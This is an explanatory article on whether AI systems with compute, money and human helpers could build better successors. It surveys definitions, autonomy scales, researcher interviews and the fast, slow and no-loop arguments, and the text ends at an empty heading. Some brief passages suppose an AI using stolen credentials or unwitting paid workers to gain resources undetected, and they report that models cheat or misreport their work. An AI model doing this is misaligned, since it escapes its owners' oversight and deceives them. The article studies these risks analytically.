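# Whether an AI system given tools, money and human helpers could improve its own successors

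## What it would mean for an AI system to improve its successors

Recursive self-improvement means that artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that an intelligent enough machine could design machines better than itself. It remained speculation for decades because AI systems could do almost none of the work of building AI. Today they write software and run experiments, and their developers use them to build later models. It is still an open question whether an AI system with computing power, a budget and the ability to direct both software and people could build a better successor, and whether that successor could do the same.

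A successor is any later AI system that an earlier one wholly or partly built, whether by changing itself or by training a new model. If this process repeated fast enough to make years of progress in months or less, the result would be what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. A slower process, or one that still depended on people at several points, would also count as recursive self-improvement.

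### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, which contains a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, mostly text and computer code. In the next stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips and takes weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant.

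In further training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards success. In one common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers that beat the group's average more likely. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), traces this method to the DeepSeekMath project. Nobody has to write example answers for this method, but a person or a machine has to supply the problems and a reliable way to score the answers.

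Developers then test the model for ability and danger, and put it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness lets the model work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, and can matter as much as the weights. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, a system named Tycho scored 100 on every public game, while AI-revised harnesses averaged about 40 on twenty of them.

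So there are several places to look for an improvement, and they differ greatly in how long one attempt takes:

- **The harness.** An agent can rewrite it and try the new version within minutes or hours, with no retraining.
- **The data.** Better examples or harder practice problems help only after another round of training.
- **The training method.** Some changes give the same capability for less computing power (compute, for short). Researchers call the saving a compute multiplier.
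- **The weights.** Further training changes them directly. A short run on an existing model costs far less than a new pretraining run.
- **The chips.** Faster hardware helps everything above, but a new design takes years to reach data centres in quantity.

An improvement loop's generation time is how long one full cycle takes. A loop that changes only the harness could complete many cycles in a day, but one that needs a new pretraining run each cycle could not, however clever the AI system is.

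*When AI builds itself* describes AI's role inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It divides the human work of building AI models into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. An AI system that built its own successor would need to do both, or find someone who could.

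### Four things that people call self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers very different achievements, and a headline about one can easily pass for evidence of another.

The most modest form of self-improvement is a system improving its output. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. Liu and colleagues include in this category methods such as Self-Refine, in which a single model performs all three steps. The revision sometimes makes the answer worse. Even when it helps, the system starts the next task with the same weights and harness.

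A system can also improve its harness. It might write a new tool, reorganise its memory or change the order in which it plans and checks its work. Later tasks benefit from these changes, but the model's weights stay fixed.

Improving the next model means changing its weights. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter discards the poor attempts, and training on the rest produces a better model, which then repeats the process. A later system, Absolute Zero, generates its own practice tasks and checks them by running code. These systems take over some of the work of making training data. People still design the training procedure, including the rule for which data to keep, and it stays the same from round to round.

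The last achievement is improving the ability to make improvements, and only this makes the loop recursive. A little notation helps. In simplified form, Liu and colleagues describe any improvement as

X′ = I(X, F)

where X is the thing under improvement, F is the feedback on how well it works, X′ is the new version, and I is the "improver": whatever proposes changes, evaluates them, selects among them and applies them. In ordinary self-improvement X changes every round and I does not. A fixed improver can produce a long run of better systems, and it may also run out of useful changes to make. In recursive self-improvement the improver is itself one of the things that change, so a later round can draw on a better I than an earlier one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same distinction in the 2000s, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), defining recursive self-improvement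 as the kind that expands a system's capacity to improve, beyond its performance on tasks.

When the improver is an AI model doing AI research, the third and fourth achievements can merge. A better model may also be a better researcher, in which case training it improves X and I together. But a successor that scores higher on mathematics may be no better at choosing experiments, and then the loop has produced a better model without getting better at improving models.

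*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets the standard that a revised improvement procedure must produce better later improvements than the old one did under matched conditions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) specifies some of those conditions. The updated improver must get the same starting agents and the same budget, and researchers must identify any part of the search or scoring that stayed fixed throughout. Without such a comparison, rising scores may only reflect the use of more compute. In robotics, according to *Who Improves the Robot?*, few projects update the procedure at all, and fewer still show that doing so helped.

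### Why computing power, money and people matter

A model by itself is a file of numbers and cannot train a successor. Running it takes chips, and training a comparable model takes many more, along with electricity, data, storage and engineers to deal with failures. A model with compute, a budget and people to call on is more like a research organisation in which a machine does some or all of the thinking than a program editing its own code.

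*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a distributed system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, with no single AI rewriting itself. This is the more realistic picture of the loop. The process is recursive because the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper uses a separate term, "autonomous recursive self-improvement", for cases in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction, and asks anyone claiming it to specify how much people still do and where. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently.

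How the system gets its resources also matters. Usually an owner grants them, as when a company assigns its agents a share of a computing cluster, sets a spending limit and tells staff to carry out what the agents propose. The owner can see the bill and withdraw any of these resources. A system could also obtain resources that nobody granted it, for instance by using stolen passwords to run on someone else's servers, or by paying people who do not know they are working for an AI.

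The two cases require different evidence. If the system has been granted resources, the main question is whether it can turn compute and labour into a better successor. A system acting without permission would need the same ability, and would also have to acquire the resources and keep them without its owner or its victims noticing. How hard it is to get and keep them undetected depends on what the system is improving. Revising a harness takes little computing power, but pretraining a frontier model takes a data centre's worth, and the data centre's owners would probably notice the loss.

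### A scale of autonomy

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap titled *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* gives the rising cost of developing advanced models as one motive for the roadmap. The roadmap sorts systems into five levels by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels, and the table adds an example of each.

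| Level | What the AI controls | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | Runs a training job to a written plan |
| 2 | Diagnosing its weak spots and choosing how to fix them | Finds that it fails at long calculations and picks a remedy |
| 3 | What the model learns next | Writes its own practice problems and selects among them |
| 4 | How it adapts after release | Updates its skills from what happens in use |
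| 5 | The improvement process itself | Redesigns the method that will produce later upgrades |

The researchers classified 491 existing papers on this scale, putting 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. The Level 5 figure counts papers in which an AI alters some improvement process, often a small one, but The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. The roadmap distinguishes between structural recursion, which roughly means that a system can change how it improves, and effective recursion, which means that those changes help.

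Under the roadmap, people can still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant access to resources and veto a release, even at the top level. The scale measures control rather than speed or danger, so a Level 5 system could be slow, cheap and closely supervised, while a Level 2 system could greatly speed up a large company's research.

A single level also hides how much AI's autonomy varies between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, reports how nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of development task, using a different five-step scale. The ratings ranged from AI following procedures set by people to AI planning and carrying out work within goals set by people. No kind of task reached the top step, where AI also chooses the research objectives. An expert named Yang, whose view Der Spiegel (2026) reported,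 makes a similar distinction. Yang says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks alone, whereas people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

### Three positions, and how researchers divide

Those who expect a fast loop think once AI can do AI research, each generation will build a better one sooner than the last did, and years of progress will happen in months. Those who expect a slow loop think AI will keep speeding up the research, but the need for computing power, experiments and human checking will keep each generation to roughly the pace of ordinary industry. Those who expect no loop think each gain will contribute too little to the next to keep the process going, because AI lacks some necessary ability or because improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at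 finding them.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls the first view "almost the default story of AI progress" but disputes part of it, arguing that automated AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all fields. Anthropic outlines three futures that roughly match the three positions. It considers a stall unlikely, thinks the world is probably heading for large efficiency gains with people still choosing the direction, and finds full recursive self-improvement plausible. Anthropic sells this technology, so its forecast is hardly neutral.

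*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers a wider range of opinion. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

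Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research, and eventually runs whole research cycles. Their predictions diverged beyond that point. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

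In explaining their doubts, eleven participants raised computing power as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since an AI can already produce many ideas. Similarly, one researcher at a frontier company said that human time is a constraint until a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. In the notation above, these are all claims about I, the improver, and in particular about its ability to select.

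The clearest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said that they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out false, and that colleagues in academia risked their reputations or funding by discussing the subject. A professor described academic doubt as partly a habit: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Sceptics said that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate.

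The study is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people hold them. Field and colleagues did not sample at random. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to take part. One author devised the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, helped sort participants into camps. The definition participants heard was also broad, covering any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which requires much less than replacing the people who develop them.

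The interviews are also out of date. Four participants proposed tracking progress by the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. They described systems that could do one or two hours of software work and looked ahead to research projects of 40 hours or more. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a measure of this kind, based on the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure.

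## The case that such a system could improve its successors quickly

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument for a fast loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any machine could test it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

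Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objects that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. Good also thought that someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, and that its designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought. The date was wrong, and developers reached today's models mainly by training networks on large amounts of data. But Good's argument about what would happen once such a machine existed does not depend on either prediction.

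The argument depends on a step that Good left out. A machine that can design a better machine might manage only a tiny improvement, or take decades to do it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the repetition that Good took for granted, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and other intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds roughly that an increase in a system's intelligence produces a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

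### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain why the gains might build on each other. He argued that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or take off, and that steady progress at a human pace was the least likely result. The post appeared during his online debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly.

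Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gave a longer version of the argument. People invented farming, science and computers, and each made later discoveries easier, but none let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic learning procedures. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, by moving to more hardware or improving its own algorithms, and then use the improved mind to look for the next change. Yudkowsky therefore expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

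Yudkowsky illustrated this by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because this was above 1, the reaction kept growing, doubling every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The analogy separates two quantities that matter in any such loop, the size of the return on each round and how soon it arrives.

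For AI, a return below 1 would mean that each improvement led to a smaller one until progress stopped. A return slightly above 1 would resemble ordinary economic growth, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. Explosive growth would require a large return that also comes quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

### The argument as its supporters make it now

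*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a full modern statement of the case. Its 22 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research and development (R&D). The paper concentrates on an intelligence explosion that comes from software alone. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also signed it, had covered that idea in a March 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

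The argument has five steps:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. AI can come to do that task as well as people.
3. Developers can copy AI labour and run it fast.
4. Better software goes back to work at once, without new factories.
5. So each gain raises the rate of the next.

Designing AI is intellectual work, and Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may automate it before most other work. It happens almost entirely on computers, and many of its results have a clear measure of success. AI companies also have better data on their own research than on other jobs, and the first to automate that research would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

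The claim that AI can come to do this work rests mainly on recent trends. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could finish projects that take an expert several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative and list many current weaknesses. For example, models sometimes cheat or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude only that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

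Copying a model could provide the equivalent of millions of researchers. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the frontier companies employ.

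This calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models. It estimates how much machine labour the chips could supply if the labour were good enough, but not whether so many researchers could find useful things to do at the same time. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many human researchers, or if those researchers worked ten times slower.

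The workforce could also grow without new chips, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to run a model of a given ability. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a developer could run a hundred times as many AI researchers for the same money within eight months to a little over two years. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

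The speed of the loop depends on how soon an improvement goes back into use. A better chip takes years to arrive, but a better training method or a more efficient way to run a model can help with the next round of research almost immediately. Yudkowsky makes the same point about chip factories. Ord argues that researchers have neglected the loop's generation time (how long each round takes), and that the most extreme kinds of growth would require it to shrink towards zero.

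Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and this has never led to runaway improvement. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because it could eventually do all of a researcher's job, whereas chip design software helps with only part of an engineer's. Every improvement to the AI would then speed up the whole research process.

That still does not guarantee acceleration, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. In the Forethought argument, each software improvement makes the AI workforce larger or better but also leaves it with harder problems to solve. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, progress speeds up, and otherwise it slows down. Using central estimates from past AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The first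 doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about three-quarters as long as the one before. This result assumes that the historical pattern holds and that nothing else slows progress.

They do discuss what else might get in the way. The table sets out their answers, and what they concede.

| Possible brake | Why it might not stop the loop | What remains uncertain |
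|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | AI labour may grow faster than the difficulty | The estimates rest on limited data, from years when computing power was also growing fast |
| Experiments need computing power | Researchers may get better at predicting large-scale results from small, cheap tests | If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion |
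| Training data runs short | Models can learn from their own attempts wherever a machine can check the result | Fields such as biology may depend on slow and costly feedback from the real world |
| Some tasks resist automation | Fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle still lead to explosive growth | No one has good data on which tasks will resist, or how much they would hold progress back |
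| Training runs can take three months or more | Developers can keep improving an existing model, and more efficient training shortens the run | It is unclear how far either approach can go |

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Three ways for improvements to build up

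*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes three mechanisms for recursive self-improvement, including the one people usually imagine, in which an AI rewrites its own code. It compares all three with the ways human abilities grew.

One mechanism, which has been likened to genetic evolution, is the improvement of code and designs, including network architectures, training algorithms and chips. A better design raises the ability that a system could reach with ideal data and enough computing power, and may let it reach a given ability with less of both. Human genes change over many generations, but an AI system's code can be edited quickly and precisely. Design changes could therefore matter much more for AI than genetic changes have mattered for people since our species appeared.

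Better data could also improve successors, in a way comparable to human culture. When a model spends a long time on a hard problem, it produces something that it or another model can reuse, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of notes. A later model can look this up while it works. Developers can also train the later model on it, so that the model immediately gives answers that once took long reasoning and can spend its effort on harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way. Its design stayed fixed while it repeatedly searched for good moves and trained on what it found, so that each new search began from a better starting point.

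The remaining mechanism is division of labour among many agents. Specialists get more done with the same resources, which frees resources for more agents and for specialities that the group could not previously support. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every relevant book to hand. AI groups might also avoid some of the inefficiencies of human organisations, since a central agent could communicate directly with every other agent, without layers of managers.

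The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. AlphaZero shows that a data loop can greatly improve a system, though in games with exact rules and an undisputed winner. Division of labour is more speculative, because today's groups of agents mostly gain by working in parallel, and their specialists are often copies of one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether division of labour will play a major part. They also think any of these loops could stall if methods of judging the results do not improve as quickly as the systems.

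In the fast case, progress does not depend on any one of the three mechanisms. A group of agents could produce better training data, the next model could use what it learned to find a more efficient design, and that design would let the developer run a larger group.

### How tools, money and helpers lower the starting point

Good's argument began with a machine better than every person at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky thought this was far more than the argument needed. A system that was very good at building AI could start the process even if it was poor at, say, charming or manipulating people.

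Yudkowsky tried to set limits on how capable the first system would have to be. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, but it went through a vast number of organisms. Human engineers understand much more but can try far fewer designs. An AI system might fall between them, making cruder changes than a computer scientist would but many more of them, and using each success to improve its next search. Natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next change to the genes. Yudkowsky's median guess was that a takeoff would need much more than an improved version of the optimising software of the time, and significantly less than a very fast artificial version of the mathematician John von Neumann running many lines of research at once.

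Yudkowsky also allowed for a less convenient possibility, in which an AI contributes very little to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people. Until then, human scientists have to keep improving it. AI companies are doing roughly this now, and it is why helpers matter so much to the argument. A system that writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments cannot run a research programme alone. If people choose the experiments, its code can still go into a successor that may choose them better.

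Tools can make up for other weaknesses. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can use a program to do them, and one that cannot remember a whole project can search its records. Money buys computing time for more copies and experiments, and it can also pay for physical work. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI without a body gets such work done by emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised results within 72 hours. A fixed budget would also buy more computing each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends in hardware and software continue. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

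This kind of help makes it easier for a loop to start but does not make it fast. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, and AI reduces the time for nine of them to almost nothing while a person does the tenth. The project now takes about a tenth as long, and further improvement in those nine steps makes little difference. To go faster, AI has to take over the last step or help the person do it more quickly. Rapid improvement therefore requires each generation of AI to take over more of its helpers' work, which also leaves people less able to see and influence what is being done.

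### The step that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that each improvement speeds up the next. Even if millions of copies of an AI did all AI research and every improvement were put to use the same day, progress could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

The claim is also ambiguous, because a "gain" can mean two things. Ord points out that recent models of the loop mostly measure efficiency, so a gain means that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which the researchers themselves become more intelligent. More researchers of the same quality might run short of useful work. Chan and colleagues also note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for a single brilliant one. If so, models that only count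 researchers would underestimate what smarter systems could do. Ord thinks the efficiency models may give a lower bound, since an AI could also choose to work on its intelligence.

Better estimates of how much extra progress comes from extra research effort would help test this step, because they would show whether added labour outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Chan and colleagues say these estimates require figures that companies mostly keep private, on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Trials at different scales could show whether small experiments reliably predict results for large models, and so whether the supply of chips would limit overall progress.

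If the argument is right, the companies' software should improve faster and faster as AI does a growing share of the research, while the number of staff and chips stays about the same. A rising share of AI-written code would not be enough to show this, since the code might be replacing human work without adding to it. The most direct test would be the matched comparison described earlier, between the successors built by an older and a newer AI system.

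## The case that progress would be slow, or that no loop would form

An intelligence explosion requires the whole process of building an AI model to get much faster, but some parts of that process depend little on how clever the AI is. Those who expect a slow loop think experiments, training runs and human checking will limit its speed. Others doubt the loop would form at all, because they think the ability to build better AI belongs to a whole civilisation rather than to any one mind.

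### The limit on partial automation

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up for the whole job is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80% of the work 10 times faster. That part falls from 80 days to 8. The other 20 days do not change, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than 5 times faster.

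| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

"Share" here means share of time. A company whose AI writes 80% of its code has not necessarily sped up 80% of its research, because writing code may have taken much less than 80% of its researchers' time.

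At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as engineers merged more AI-written code. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. People had missed those bugs, so the estimate is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It does not show that AI could replace human reviewers, because AI would also have to catch the bugs that people do find.

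Anthropic also argues that the work only people can do may be a small part of the total, and estimates that choosing research directions is a single-digit percentage of it. If the figure were 5% and AI handled everything else, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times faster. But if researchers spent half of a project waiting for experiments, and nobody could shorten the wait, the project could go at most twice as fast, however much of the other work AI did.

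### Training runs, chips and Erdil's forecast

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the delays in three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, so the case for a fast loop depends mostly on software. But if each generation needed a new three-month pretraining run, only two generations would fit into six months, and each would have to deliver five years' worth of progress for the total to reach ten years. Improving a model between runs could ease this limit, though no one knows by how much.

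The supply of computing power could also slow progress. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, the expansion of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits, along with a sudden loss of chips or power.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that progress would be slower in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted the debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and released it on November 27, 2026. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect a "software-only singularity", by which he means something like ten years of progress in six months, driven by software alone on a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

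For research to run 20 times faster than it does now, Amdahl's law implies that AI would have to take over at least 95% of the work, measured by the time it takes today, even if AI did that part instantly.

According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. Patel's summary does not define "full automation", which could mean automating all jobs or something narrower.

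Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate, and he expects the faster progress to remove many of AI's present weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something. This assumes much of what Erdil disputes, because AI would have to do the research that fixes its slow learning while it still learned slowly.

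Erdil's forecast is slow only by comparison. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His dates may also have moved closer. An earlier interview with Patel, which Erdil gave with Tamay Besiroglu, began with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", referring to artificial general intelligence. His 2040 date for full automation is only fourteen years away, though the two milestones may not be the same.

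Matthew Barnett also named data and computing power as bottlenecks, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on reactions to Anthropic's account of its progress. His view is not quite independent of Erdil's, since Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company Erdil helped launch.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to the objection about data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public pretraining datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The datasets had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which took no expertise in other fields. An AI that was good at AI research could presumably do the same work. But the finding concerns pretraining, so it is weaker evidence about skills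 that people learn over years in a job or a laboratory. Testing a new dataset also requires training a model on it, so the work would still need computing power.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture as well as a brain. He wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, speaking a language of fewer than 5,000 words, and could have done little with the gift. He added that even today, people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet concluded that improving an AI's "brain" alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not make the whole factory more productive.

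Chollet argued that civilisation builds AI, using its books, computers, mathematics and science, and that no individual human or AI could build an AI more intelligent than itself. He thought civilisation was getting better at solving problems, but at a steady rate. By his reckoning, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous half-century. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* (AI Podcast Clips), he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but denied that it usually ends in an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

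Yudkowsky quoted and answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He objected that many of Chollet's arguments would also prove that people cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and the cleverest of them does not build rockets. He also argued that differences between people tell us little about what other kinds of mind could do, because all human brains are similar in size and design.

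Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He took this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace gives the chance of another head as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

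After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two-thirds. It can estimate the bias of any such coin within a few hundred flips. A rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is ideal for one coin and poor for most others, so Laplace's rule is more general in a useful sense. The theorem gives worlds without patterns the same weight as any others, but AI research takes place in a world that has patterns.

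Yudkowsky's most concrete example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game the way Chollet described, through old games, teachers and stronger opponents, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days. So a single system can outdo the accumulated skill of a civilisation, at least in a game. But experiments in AI research cost far more than games of Go, and their results can be harder to interpret.

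An AI system with tools, money and human helpers has much of what Chollet thought an isolated mind would lack. It has learned from civilisation's writings, and it can search the scientific literature, run software and ask specialists for help. His warning about a "brain in jar" hardly applies to an agent working inside a large company. His point about bodies also matters less here, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers.

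But giving an AI system access to laboratories, staff and factories does not make them work faster. A new model might read a laboratory's records in minutes, but the staff still think at human speed and a chip factory still takes years to build. Chollet's objection then becomes a claim about bottlenecks, close to Erdil's. It is also unclear how much of the improvement would come from the AI. If people choose the experiments and catch the mistakes, they may contribute as much to a better successor as the AI does. If nearly all the improvement came from the people and tools around the AI, an older and a newer model with the same help would build equally good successors.

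Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but that now looks doubtful. Anthropic's trouble with code review, for example, is a shortage of human attention. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster, partly because they would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. If they kept their existing mix of work, Amdahl's law implies that thinking would have to take up about 98% of their current time to produce that speed-up. If experiments took up even a tenth of that time and nobody could shorten them, progress could be at most 10 times faster.

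In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky conceded more on the pace of science, broadly agreeing that recent progress had been steady. But he blamed bureaucracy and pointed out that the world economy, whose growth also fuels further growth, has grown exponentially. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a conclusion similar to Chollet's with a different argument. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

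### What the "self" in self-improvement is

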